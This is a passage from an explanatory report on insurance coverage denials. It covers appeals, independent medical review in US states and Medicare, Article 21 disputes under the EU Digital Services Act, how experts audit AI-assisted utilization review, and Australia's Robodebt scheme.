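| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The three ranges overlap too much to show which type of denial is most often wrong, but at least one in six nursing facility denials was overturned on review. That is a serious problem even if many of the patients had sent incomplete records, because the plans could have asked for what was missing.

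HHS OIG suggests that Medicare Advantage plans review appeals more closely because an independent reviewer will see any denial they uphold. A less flattering explanation, from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), is that an insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to reverse a denial than to risk losing before the independent reviewer, where a loss would lower the plan's star rating, Medicare's public measure of quality.

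Insurers reverse far fewer of their denials for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals than for skilled nursing facilities, which suggests that avoiding independent review is not their only reason for reversing denials. In traditional Medicare in 2023, an average stay cost $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital. Insurers may concede the cheaper cases, or they may make more mistakes on nursing facility requests. Independent specialists would have to recheck the files to tell which.

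### Who does not appeal

Many people don't know they can challenge a denial. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was lowest among marketplace customers, at 34%, compared with 58% of people in Medicare. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year filed a formal appeal.

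An appeal also takes time, which a patient leaving hospital may not have. KFF reports that denials delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Some families might pay for the care themselves or take the patient home sooner. Clemens appealed immediately, but a patient in her condition with nobody to help might not have been able to.

Doctors and hospitals file many appeals for their patients, and they have to consider the cost. An hour of staff time may cost more than the $60 a doctor loses when an insurer downcodes a visit. The post-hospital figures fit this explanation, since appeals were most common for long-term care hospitals and least common for skilled nursing facilities. Doctors may also be more determined to appeal for sicker patients.

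How many of the 885 unappealed denials were wrong probably depends on why they weren't appealed. If doctors appeal their strongest cases, the rest are less often wrong. If patients give up because they are ill, poor or unaware of their rights, the rest could be wrong about as often as the appealed ones. Both probably happen, so the 80.7% overturn rate is not a reliable estimate for the unappealed denials.

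The figures omit people in self-funded employer plans, which publish no prior authorization data. They also omit patients whose doctors expected a refusal and so never sent a request.

### Appeals that software writes

Language models can reduce the work of appealing. They already make authorization requests faster to write, and an appeal letter is similar. A patient could use one to turn the plan's guideline and her medical records into an argument that addresses each criterion.

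KFF lists help with appeals as a possible benefit of AI, and also raises concerns about accuracy, privacy and bias. Little public evidence exists on whether patients who use these tools win more appeals. Published appeal figures do not identify which letters software drafted, and a company's success rate could reflect the cases it chose to accept. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with new denials, then compare how many in each half received the care they had been denied.

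A test of a free appeal tool should compare how many patients win, not overturn rates. In the example of 1,000 denials, patients file 115 appeals and win 93, an overturn rate of 81%. Suppose the tool raises the number of appeals to 400 but the overturn rate falls to 50% because people also appeal weaker cases. The tool would look like a failure by its overturn rate, even though 200 patients would win instead of 93.

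The letters can also contain errors. A model might invent a study or claim that a patient has already tried a drug when she has not. If the reviewer notices the error, the patient loses credibility, and if the reviewer misses it, the plan may approve treatment she does not need. Someone who knows the case has to check each factual claim against the records, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

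More appeals would mean more work for second reviewers, but how much more depends on the kind of denial. If appeals in Medicare Advantage doubled and each took half an hour, the industry would need about 120 more full-time reviewers for some 33 million enrollees. If HealthCare.gov customers appealed 10% of denied claims instead of 0.3%, the number of reviewers needed would rise from about 65 to more than 2,100. Clerks could handle many of those disputes, because they would concern billing codes or missing forms.

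If insurers did not hire enough people, they could shorten each review or have another language model summarize the appeal letters. The summary could omit a fact that the patient's tool had included, and the doctor might not see it. The federal rules on second reviewers would still apply, but they set no minimum time for a review.

A large increase in appeals would also give insurers more reason to prevent wrong denials, though probably not enough. Using the earlier cost figures for the referral threshold, even if every wrong denial led to an appeal, reviewing a denial before issuing it would save the insurer money only when the chance of error was above 29%. That is far higher than the threshold when harm to the patient is included.

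## Independent review by outside experts and tribunals

When a health plan rejects a first appeal, the same organization has refused the patient twice. It chose both reviewers, and it or the employer sponsoring the plan would have had to pay if either reviewer had approved the claim. Independent review gives the decision to someone with no financial stake in the result, which removes one reason for a wrong denial. The new reviewer may not know more, however, because much of the file still comes from the plan.

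In US health insurance, independent review usually means external medical review. An independent review organization, a company that recruits clinicians and sells their reviews, assigns a doctor to decide whether the plan must cover care it has denied. Medicare appeals can also go to judges, and in the EU, private bodies hear disputes about online platforms.

### How a case reaches an outside doctor

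Suppose the child who needs hospital monitoring for seizures belongs to a California plan, and the plan has refused again on appeal. The parents can apply free of charge for the state's Independent Medical Review. According to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *2024 Annual Report*, members qualify if the plan denied, changed or delayed care because it considered the care medically unnecessary or experimental. The parents must normally complain to the plan first and give it 30 days to answer, but they can go straight to the department if the child's health is in serious and immediate danger.

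The department then picks the review company. Since January 2026 it has divided cases between two, Maximus and Managed Medical Review Organization, according to a letter to health plans, *Introduction of a New Independent Medical Review Organization* (Mapile, 2025). In Iowa, the insurance commissioner rotates cases among approved companies. The Iowa Administrative Code (2026) gives a company two business days to report a conflict of interest. The state's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, excludes companies with ownership ties to a health plan or to a trade association of plans or providers. It also excludes reviewers with a significant professional, family or financial connection to the insurer.

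Oregon Administrative Rule 836-053-1317 is one of the more exact rules on expertise. The orthopedic surgeon who approved the child's denial would not qualify under it, since reviewers need at least five years of recent clinical experience with the same or similar conditions, except in rare fields where the only experts are researchers.

In California, the plan must send the review company the medical records and everything else the plan considered, but it cannot send notes it never received.

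The decision binds the plan. If the parents win, the plan has five working days to authorize the care or pay for care the child has already received. The department fined Anthem Blue Cross $690,000 for paying late after such decisions.

### Medicare's contractor and judges

If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds any part of a denial on appeal, it must send the case to a contractor hired by CMS, so the patient does not have to apply for this first outside review. According to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, C2C Innovative Solutions replaced Maximus as the contractor on May 1, 2026. KFF's figures show that plans fully upheld about 90,000 prior authorization denials on appeal in 2024, so at least that many cases should have gone to the contractor. This requirement protects patients who are too ill or discouraged to file a second appeal, but it does not help the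 far larger number who never filed a first one.

The contractor has 72 hours to decide an urgent case, 30 days for most other care the patient has not yet received, and 60 days for a disputed payment. It can usually take up to 14 more days if the patient asks for an extension or the file is incomplete.

If the contractor also refuses, the patient can request a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official in the health department who decides Medicare disputes. CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart* lists a minimum of $200 in dispute for this hearing. Further appeals go to the Medicare Appeals Council and then, if at least $1,960 is in dispute, to a federal court.

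A judge is usually a lawyer and may know less medicine than the contractor's reviewer. But the patient can speak at the hearing, and a judge is better able to decide what a coverage rule means, for example whether a patient's lack of help at home counts in deciding if she still needs nursing care. Neither the judge nor the Council has a statutory deadline, so a hearing is more useful to someone disputing a bill than to someone who needs treatment this month.

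### How often outside reviewers disagree with the plan

California's health plan regulator closed 5,204 applications for independent review in 2024. A third ended without a result because the member had skipped the plan's own process, had not answered questions, had withdrawn or was ineligible. Of the other 3,477, outside reviewers overturned the plan's denial in 51% and upheld it in 27%. In the remaining 22%, about 765 cases, the plan reversed its denial after the member applied. Reviewers overturned 65% of the denials they ruled on.

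Those 765 reversals suggest that independent review works partly as a threat. But as with first appeals, a plan may concede only because conceding is cheaper. *Notice of Rate Changes for Independent Medical Reviews* (Mapile, 2025) lists Maximus's fee for a standard medical-necessity review by one doctor as $726, none of which members pay. If a plan expects to lose 65% of the time, contesting a $1,500 scan costs it an average of $726 + 0.65 × $1,500 = $1,701, which is more than the scan. At that fee and loss rate, a plan saves money by conceding any service that costs less than about $2,070.

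California's program for workers' compensation, which insures people against injuries at work, has very different results. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Maximus received 201,037 applications in 2025 and issued 152,351 decisions, on average six or seven days after receiving all the records. The California Department of Industrial Relations (2026) puts the overturn rate at 10.2% of treatment requests, down from 12.7% in 2024.

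Maximus ran both programs in those years, so a general bias toward insurers or patients cannot explain the gap. One likely reason is the review standard, since workers' compensation reviewers rely mainly on the state's own treatment guidelines. Another is that some clinics may routinely contest every refusal, which would send many weak cases to reviewers. CWCI's *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, from a workers' compensation research institute, highlights the role of high-volume providers in driving disputes.

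New York falls between the two. Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues studied 51,394 external appeals there, and reviewers overturned the denial in 46.7% of them, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*.

| System | Period | Decisions by outside reviewers | Overturned |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| California health plans | 2024 | About 2,700 | 65% |
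| California workers' compensation | 2025 | 152,351 | 10.2% of treatment requests |
| New York health plans | May 2019 to December 2025 | 51,394 | 46.7% |

New York's overturn rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025. MHANYS, a state mental health association, reports that yearly appeals rose from 4,128 to 9,805 over the same period. The study's data begin on May 31, 2019, so the 2019 count omits the first five months, and monthly appeals probably rose by about half. Still, if most of the additional appeals had been weak, the overturn rate should have fallen. Plans may have issued more bad denials, or patients and doctors may have become better at appealing.

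Healthcare Dive reports that overturn rates also varied by insurer, from about 36% to 85%. These rates are a poor way to rank insurers because they also depend on the type of care. Reviewers overturned 78.4% of home healthcare denials, so a plan with many disputes over home care would have a high rate even if its other decisions were sound. Bruch also noted that reviewers may have seen information the plan lacked.

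### Who chooses the reviewer

If an insurer chooses the company that conducts an outside review, the company has a reason to keep the insurer satisfied, because the insurer needs reviews every year while a patient will probably need only one.

This risk is greatest in the federal process that self-funded employer plans use. Reinhart's *Health Care Reform*, a law firm's summary of the original rules, explains that the plan itself contracts with at least three accredited review organizations, then rotates cases among them or picks one at random. The organizations may not receive financial incentives based on how likely they are to support a denial. Rotation stops the plan from sending a difficult case to the organization most likely to side with it. But the plan might still decline to renew its contract with an organization whose decisions it disliked.

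Iowa and California avoid most of this problem because a regulator assigns each case. But a review company there may still depend on insurers for other income if it also sells them reviews for their internal appeals. In an older paper, the National Association of Independent Review Organizations (NAIRO) says its 19 member companies work on both internal and external appeals.

### When experts disagree

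A single outside doctor can be wrong too. California uses three reviewers for experimental treatments, at a standard Maximus fee of $2,607, and three-person panels could help in other difficult cases. If each reviewer has a 70% chance of deciding a hard case correctly and their errors are independent, a majority of three would be right 78.4% of the time. Maximus charges $413 for each additional reviewer in a medical-necessity case, so two more cost $826. At that price for a gain of 8.4 percentage points, the panel is worth its cost when a wrong decision does more than about $9,800 of harm. It would make sense for a long hospital stay but not for most scans.

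The calculation fails if all three doctors read the same incomplete file, since they would then tend to make the same mistake.

Some of the variation between states may reflect real disagreement among reviewers. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* summarizes a study by University of California researchers of 51,236 reviews from California, New York, Washington and Oregon between 2019 and 2023. Reviewers overturned most denials in California but upheld more than two-thirds in Washington. The cases may have differed, so a direct test of disagreement would give reviewers in both states the same files.

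### One patient wins and the rule stays

An outside reviewer's decision obliges the plan to cover only that patient's care. If the plan refused a child because its guideline recommends home monitoring, it will probably refuse the next child with the same condition.

In the four-state study, overturn rates for genetic tests related to cancer ranged from 7.3% for melanoma to 54.8% for ovarian cancer. The researchers suggested that a high rate may mean a coverage policy no longer reflects the evidence. They also noted that fewer than 1% of patients exhaust their plan's appeals. At those rates, if a rule denied 1,000 people an ovarian cancer test, at most ten would reach an outside reviewer, and five or six would win. The plan could lose more than half of these reviews and still save money by keeping the rule.

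Publishing decisions makes such patterns easier to find. California's *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend* database contains every decision since 2001. Kwei's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* describes a public dashboard in Maryland that shows denials and complaints by company and type of service. Someone still has to act on the patterns, and a 2025 California bill, SB 363, proposed penalties for each case an insurer lost or conceded above a threshold. Because the bill counted concessions, an insurer could not avoid the penalty by giving in just before the reviewer ruled. But it could reduce its count by making appeals harder, so a regulator would also need to track how many patients apply.

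### Online platforms and Article 21

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act creates outside review for a much larger volume of decisions. Users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies. National regulators certify each body for up to five years. The body must be independent and have expertise in some type of illegal content or platform rules, and its members' pay must not depend on who wins. The service is usually free or cheap for users, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins.

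The outside bodies review a tiny share of disputes. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

The caseload has since grown. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and found about 12,400 eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff check whether the platform followed its own policies. They made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average, and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases where they could examine the content.

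In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the Appeals Centre decided for the user by default. Counting those cases, users won 88% of the time, but a default shows only that the platform failed to send the material. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the Appeals Centre could review the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review. Platforms sometimes explain why they withhold material. YouTube said in 2025 that the Appeals Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, as The Sun (Malaysia) reported, and the two later agreed on how to share data.

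Platforms must engage with the process in good faith but don't have to follow the decision. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a German body where two of them work. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. These shares include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta.

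Under Article 21 the user picks the body, which creates the opposite risk from the one in employer health plans. A body known for siding with users could attract more cases and fees. Assigning cases by rotation would reduce this risk, as long as each body had the right language and expertise.

Organized groups have used Article 21 to examine moderation across many posts. digiQ, a Slovak association, submitted posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others. Most were in Slovak and had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or received no assessment. The Appeals Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review, which is useful evidence of a weakness in Slovak-language moderation. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two similar groups, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

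### AI in the independent reviewer's office

Review companies have begun to decide how they will use AI themselves. In a position paper of May 29, 2026, NAIRO accepts that software may sort records, build timelines, match a case to guidelines, check documents for inconsistencies and prepare a "first-pass synthesis", but says a qualified person must make the final decision. It also wants companies to train reviewers to question the software's output, and to document audit trails and the power to override that output in each case.

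NAIRO's members have a financial interest in both halves of this position. They sell human reviews, so requiring a human decision protects their business, and software that prepares the file lowers their costs. If a company earns a flat $726 per review and pays its doctor $250 an hour, cutting the review from two hours to one saves it $250. The paper also promotes NAIRO's members as the best placed to do this work and treats the insurers' voluntary 2025 pledge as part of a federal minimum standard. This doesn't make the position wrong, but it is a reason to examine what the software would do before the doctor decides.

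Suppose the child's file has 400 pages, and only page 212 records that the child stopped breathing during a seizure. A timeline with page references could help the doctor find that note. Matching the file to a guideline is riskier, because the software has to determine whether the note satisfies a criterion. A synthesis that concludes "stable, suitable for home monitoring" could sway the doctor before she reads the file, even though she has no financial reason to agree with it. None of NAIRO's five principles requires her to open the underlying records.

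Using similar software at both stages would make this worse. Suppose a model leaves out a decisive fact in 5% of files, and it left page 212 out of the plan's summary. An unrelated model with the same error rate would include the page 95% of the time, but the same model, given the same file, would probably omit it again.

Having reviewers first read the file independently would reduce this risk. The review company could also let the family, the treating neurologist and the plan correct the summary. The family and the neurologist would notice that the breathing episode was missing. To measure the remaining effect, the company could take old cases with known answers and remove one decisive fact from each summary. Half its reviewers would get both the summary and the file, and the other half would get only the file. If the reviewers with summaries caught fewer wrong denials, the summaries would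 be making their reading less independent.

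## How experts oversee the design and use of the system

An appeal or outside review can correct one patient's denial, but the rule or model that produced the denial stays in use. To correct the system, people have to examine it as a whole, both before it handles real requests and while it runs. Clinicians, statisticians and lawyers do this work, and the people affected by the decisions can contribute.

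### From defining the decision to stopping the system

A health plan might want software to help decide how long to cover nursing facility care, as in Carol Clemens's case. The experts first have to define the decision. "How long will this patient stay?" and "When will this patient be safe at home?" can have different answers, since some past patients left early because their insurer stopped paying. A plan that relied on very accurate predictions of length of stay could therefore still send people home too soon.

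Clinicians then write the criteria. A rule that ends coverage once a patient can walk 50 feet without help needs an exception for someone who lives up three flights of stairs. Next, specialists label past cases by recording the right answer for each one, so that developers can train and test the model.

The plan also has to decide how much worse a wrong denial is than a wrong approval, because the referral threshold depends on it. Clinicians can estimate the harm of sending a frail patient home early, but weighing that harm against higher premiums is a policy choice. A named executive should therefore make it and record the reasons.

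Testing starts with old cases that the developers held back. The plan can then run the software on new requests without showing reviewers its answers, and compare those answers with the specialists' decisions. Someone who did not build the system should approve its release and have the power to refuse.

Experts have to keep checking the system after its release. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) describes a presentation to state insurance regulators that listed what makes a use of AI risky: the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, whether the insurer can reconstruct its outputs, how quickly its behavior can change, and how much the insurer depends on outside companies. Behavior can change when a vendor updates the model or when the cases change. For example, if hospitals begin to discharge sicker patients, forecasts of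 how long patients need care will be too short if they are based on last year's cases.

The plan should decide in advance what would make it suspend the forecasts. For example, it might do so if specialists find that more than 2% of denials are wrong, and let the software only approve requests until the team finds the cause. Innovaccer, one of the WISeR contractors, offered a similar fallback when it told Medicare it would approve every request until its software was ready.

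### What each group can detect

| Group | What it can detect | Example from nursing care |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | A criterion that does not fit how patients recover | A patient who can walk 50 feet may still be unable to climb stairs |
| Statisticians | Too many errors overall or in one group | Forecasts are accurate on average but too short for people who live alone |
| Lawyers | A use of the software that breaks the law | The plan ends Medicare Advantage coverage because of a forecast alone |
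| Patients and families | Harm that the plan does not record | A daughter gives up her job to provide the care |

Each group can also overlook problems. A clinician who reads one file at a time can miss patterns across patients, and a statistician who compares forecasts with actual stays would find the forecasts very accurate even if the insurer had cut the stays short to match them.

Patients may know about harm that never appears in the data. Kwei, an official at Maryland's insurance regulator, asked participants in a series of public discussions what data could show how often people stop treatment early because they worry about coverage. If someone stops before the plan denies anything, there is no denial to count. The participants also pointed out that a glucose monitor could count as either medical equipment or a pharmacy item. If a plan splits its denials of these monitors between the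 two categories, neither total may look unusual.

### Why past decisions are poor training labels

An insurer already has thousands of labels in its records, because it approved or denied every past request. Using them to train a model is cheap, but the model will learn the insurer's mistakes along with its correct decisions.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 past denials were wrong. Patients appealed 115 of the 1,000 and won 93, and every reversal corrected a real error. If the developers relabel those 93 as approvals, 907 denials remain in the data, and 107 of them are wrong. A model that reproduced every label would score 100% in testing, but about 12% of its denials would be wrong. Adding more past cases would not help, because they would contain the same kinds of errors.

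Errors that appeals don't correct are unlikely to be random. If patients who live alone seldom appeal, most wrong denials in that group stay in the training data labeled as correct, and the model learns to deny similar requests.

A label can also measure the wrong thing. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used patients' health care costs to estimate their needs. Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithms greatly underestimated what they needed. Checking the cost records for mistakes would not have fixed this, because the records could be accurate.

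A better method is to have specialists label a random sample of medical records without seeing the original decisions. If two specialists each spend half an hour on each of 1,000 files, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about six months for one full-time clinician. Developers should record where the specialists disagree, because the system should send similar cases to a person.

### The Stanford study of utilization review

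Training on past denials is one of the main problems that Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn about in *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review*, the journal article behind their policy brief. They drew on earlier research, a review of what AI vendors offer online, and their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system. BenefitsPRO (2026), a trade publication, reports that the analysis covered 21 tools.

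The tools the researchers assessed at Stanford help providers request coverage, so the study has much less direct evidence about the tools insurers use to review requests. The researchers also say there is little concrete evidence of how well tools work in insurance. The study is therefore more useful for showing how these systems can fail than how often they do.

It also describes benefits. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, so software could quickly clear many easy cases and leave reviewers more time for hard ones. Software could also help office staff without clinical training attach the right evidence to a request, identify denials worth appealing and make insurers' letters easier to understand. Mello told KFF Health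 News that her team found "real positives alongside the risks."

Some risks come from feedback between the software and its users. A tool that predicts which appeals will succeed learns from the insurer's past behavior. If an insurer has rejected nearly every appeal for a certain therapy, the tool may advise doctors not to appeal, and the insurer will face fewer challenges to a bad policy. Mello and colleagues also warn that models can learn from the outputs staff accept, so a clerk who overlooks a detail the model invented could make the next version worse.

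They report that one large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools, which they consider too many to oversee meaningfully. A team that spent a week on each would need about 20 years. They want insurers to scrutinize most closely the tools that could wrongly mark a request as unapprovable, because such a mistake could keep a patient from getting treatment.

Mello also criticizes insurers for not releasing information that could support their claims about AI's benefits. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the software has made denials more or less accurate.

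### How to audit approvals and denials

An audit could supply much of this missing evidence. The auditor starts with a random sample of finished cases, both approvals and denials, and removes the plan's decision from each file before specialists review it. Including approvals lets the audit find treatments that the plan should have refused. It also keeps the specialists from knowing what the plan decided, as they would if every file were a denial.

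Specialists reread the records without seeing the software's score, summary or recommendation. They first use only the records the plan had at the time, then read any documents that arrived later. This lets the auditor count cases with later documents separately.

A simple random sample may contain too few complex cases, so the auditor should take extra ones and then weight the results by each group's share of all denials. Suppose a plan issued 9,000 routine denials and 1,000 complex ones, and specialists reread 200 of each. They find four errors among the routine denials (2%) and 30 among the complex ones (15%). Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 8.5%, which is far too high because complex cases make up half the sample but only a tenth of the denials. Applying each rate to its own group gives an estimated 180 routine errors and 150 complex ones, or 3.3% of all denials.

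Next, the auditor compares error rates between groups, such as patients of different races or those who live alone. Barach's method of changing a person's protected traits and rescoring the case can help, and it needs only two runs of the software per decision. But it detects bias only from the traits, and stand-ins for them, that the auditor thinks to change. When Barach corrected the decisions it flagged, the gap between groups narrowed, but not enough to meet the usual legal benchmark. Factors that looked legitimate still partly tracked the protected traits.

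The auditor looks for the cause of each error. A rule may be medically wrong, the software may have missed a note, or a reviewer may have accepted a bad recommendation. More training for reviewers would not fix a bad rule. After making a correction, the plan should audit a new sample to see whether it worked.

### What zero errors in 300 denials proves

Suppose specialists reread 300 randomly chosen denials and find that none is wrong. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of this result is

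(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that an auditor finds no errors in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance is smaller at higher error rates, so a sample of 300 with no errors gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. More generally, when an auditor finds no errors in *n* random cases, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ *n*.

For a plan that issues 100,000 denials a year, an error rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 wrong denials. The bound holds only if the specialists recognize every error. If they catch only 80% of wrong denials, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

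The result is much weaker for small groups. If 15 of the 300 patients live alone, finding no errors among them gives an upper bound of 18% on that group's error rate. If the true rate were 4%, a sample of 15 would contain no errors more than half the time. The auditor would need 74 such patients to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### From one reversal to similar cases

Auditing only appealed cases takes less work, because someone has already reviewed them twice, but it distorts how common each fault appears. Suppose two faults each cause 100 wrong denials. The first affects large hospitals, whose staff appeal 30% of the denials. The second affects patients who live alone, who appeal only 1%. The auditor would find 30 examples of the first fault and one of the second.

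An appeal can reveal an error that affects other patients. Suppose a plan reverses its denial of hospital monitoring for a child with seizures after finding that the software's summary left out that the child had stopped breathing. The plan should find out why the summary left this out. If the software could not read a scanned nursing note, the same thing may have happened in every file with scanned notes. Clinicians can reread the denials in those files, starting with patients who are still waiting for care. The plan should then contact everyone it wrongly refused, including those who never appealed.

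How far to search depends on the cause. A typing mistake may affect one patient, while a bad criterion affects everyone the plan applied it to. A faulty software update could affect every decision made since it was installed. To find these cases, the plan needs to record the software version and criteria it used for each denial. It can also keep the child's file and test future versions on it to catch the same fault if it returns.

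A reversal based on new documents may not reveal a fault in the software. But if 50 appeals succeed by adding results from the same test, the request form should include a field for those results.

### Who can require this work

| Source of the duty | What it requires or allows | Whom it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Controls on AI, and records of testing and audits on request | State-regulated insurers in at least 25 states | Does not cover self-funded employer plans |
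| NAIC evaluation tool | Questions and requests for documents during an examination | Insurers that a state chooses to examine | States do not have to use it |
| Texas law | Inspection of automated review systems at any time | Companies that do utilization review | The commissioner may inspect but need not |
| California law | Periodic assessment and revision of AI tools | Companies that do utilization review | A duty to assess does not guarantee an outside audit |
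| Canada's directive | Expert peer review of higher-impact systems | Federal departments | Does not cover private insurers |
| Accreditation | Compliance with a private organization's standards | Organizations that seek it | Often voluntary |

Texas has the strongest inspection power in the table, because its commissioner can inspect without waiting for a complaint. Canada's directive relies more on expert judgment before a system goes into use, and it requires the department to publish the review or a summary. Outsiders can then see the criticism, but a department could presumably publish a critical review and use the system anyway.

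An accreditor can refuse or withdraw its approval, which matters most when the law requires accreditation. Self-funded employer plans, for example, must use accredited organizations for outside medical reviews. But an accreditor that earns fees from the organizations it inspects has a reason to keep them as customers.

Medicare Advantage has binding rules on how plans may use algorithms, but Mello and colleagues point out that these rules do not require plans to have a process for ensuring compliance.

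The NAIC's evaluation tool, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, could make state examinations more thorough. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that 12 states began piloting the tool in March 2026, using it in examinations and general inquiries. The NAIC cannot force a state to take part, as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner explained in minutes published by NAIC (2025).

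The working group planned to present version 7.0 of the supplement for adoption in mid-November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). Examiners using this version can ask whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, and which changes require the model to be validated again. They can also ask whether human reviewers have the authority and qualifications to reverse the software's decisions, and how often they do. Examiners would learn more from the results of planted test cases than from override rates.

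Other changes narrow the tool. For example, the working group removed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", in which an apparently neutral factor, such as a postcode, stands in for race. Industry groups had opposed the question, but it matters because, in Barach's results, such factors maintained the gap between groups after his corrections.

Version 7.0 also lets regulators exclude rule-based systems, on the grounds that insurers' rate filings already provide enough oversight. That argument is more convincing for systems that set premiums than for those that deny care. An examiner who excluded rule-based systems could miss one like PxDx, which Cigna used for its bulk denials.

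### Has oversight changed a system?

There is very little public evidence that these duties have changed an insurer's software. Most of it documents a duty or a power, such as California's periodic assessments or the Texas right of inspection, without showing what happened afterwards. NAIC (2026) minutes record a participant's view that the pilot was effective because the states worked well together, but that comment praises the process and is not evidence that an insurer corrected a model.

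Some changes may have been made in private. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) explains that states will rely on their examination powers to keep the pilot's material confidential. Confidentiality makes insurers more willing to share sensitive documents, but it prevents patients and researchers from seeing whether an examination led to a correction.

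A regulator with data on many decisions can find patterns that a single rejected applicant could not see. Stewart describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examined the pooled results of iTutorGroup's hiring software and found that it systematically rejected applicants over 55. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023, but the payment does not prove that it fixed the software. Stewart's count of successful cases has the same limitation, because it includes settlements of $50,000 or more whether or not anyone changed the system.

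Medicare's warning letters to four WISeR contractors are evidence that a regulator can demand corrections, though the letters mainly concerned delays and technical failures. Bair argues in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that the pilot's evaluation should include outcomes that matter to patients. If the evaluation measured only speed and savings, a wrong denial issued on time would count as a success.

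### When a company chooses its own experts

UnitedHealth has an AI Review Board of clinicians, scientists and other experts who check its models for accuracy and fairness, according to Stateline's *AI vs. AI*. Inside experts know the system and can often get data quickly, but the company that employs them may also profit from the tool they are reviewing.

A vendor has a similar conflict of interest when it hires doctors to endorse its product. It can choose doctors who already like the idea, give them only easy cases, or ask them whether the software matches past decisions instead of whether those decisions were right. Any of these choices would make the endorsement misleading, even if every doctor on the panel answered honestly.

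The NAIC's tool could help examiners check such endorsements, but the checklist in version 7.0 no longer asks for a detailed list of subject matter experts. An insurer can name a contact or team instead, although the longer, narrative form still asks for the list. Without names and qualifications, an examiner cannot tell whether a specialist approved the criteria.

The best evidence of a board's independence would be a record of tools it rejected, delayed or forced the company to change. In the lawsuit over nursing care, UnitedHealth has to hand over records of its board's work on nH Predict, so the plaintiffs may learn whether the board ever did any of these things.

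For outside audits, the regulator should draw the sample and choose the experts, and the company should pay a fixed fee whatever the experts find. The company's staff would still need to explain how the system works but should not be able to edit the report. A regulator could also assign auditors by rotation, as Iowa does with outside medical reviewers, so that an auditor would not lose its next contract for writing a critical report.

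## Whether a qualified human reviewer is still needed

A health plan could stop having a clinician examine each denial while keeping its audits, appeals and outside reviews. Scholars disagree about whether it should. Some want a person to decide every serious denial. Others would have people hear only the appeals, require institutions to prove that the whole system works, or accept a machine that makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Australia and Michigan both removed human checks from benefit decisions on a large scale, and their experience is relevant to all of these positions.

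### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services searched for overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a yearly figure. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the department divided the yearly figure by 26 and raised a debt when the result did not match what the person had reported.

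Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no income. The software averages her annual income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income, the software calculates a debt of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

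A clerk who asked for her payslips would have seen the mistake. But the royal commission that investigated the scheme found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during its online phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). About 526,000 people received debt notices. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about A$2,000 each.

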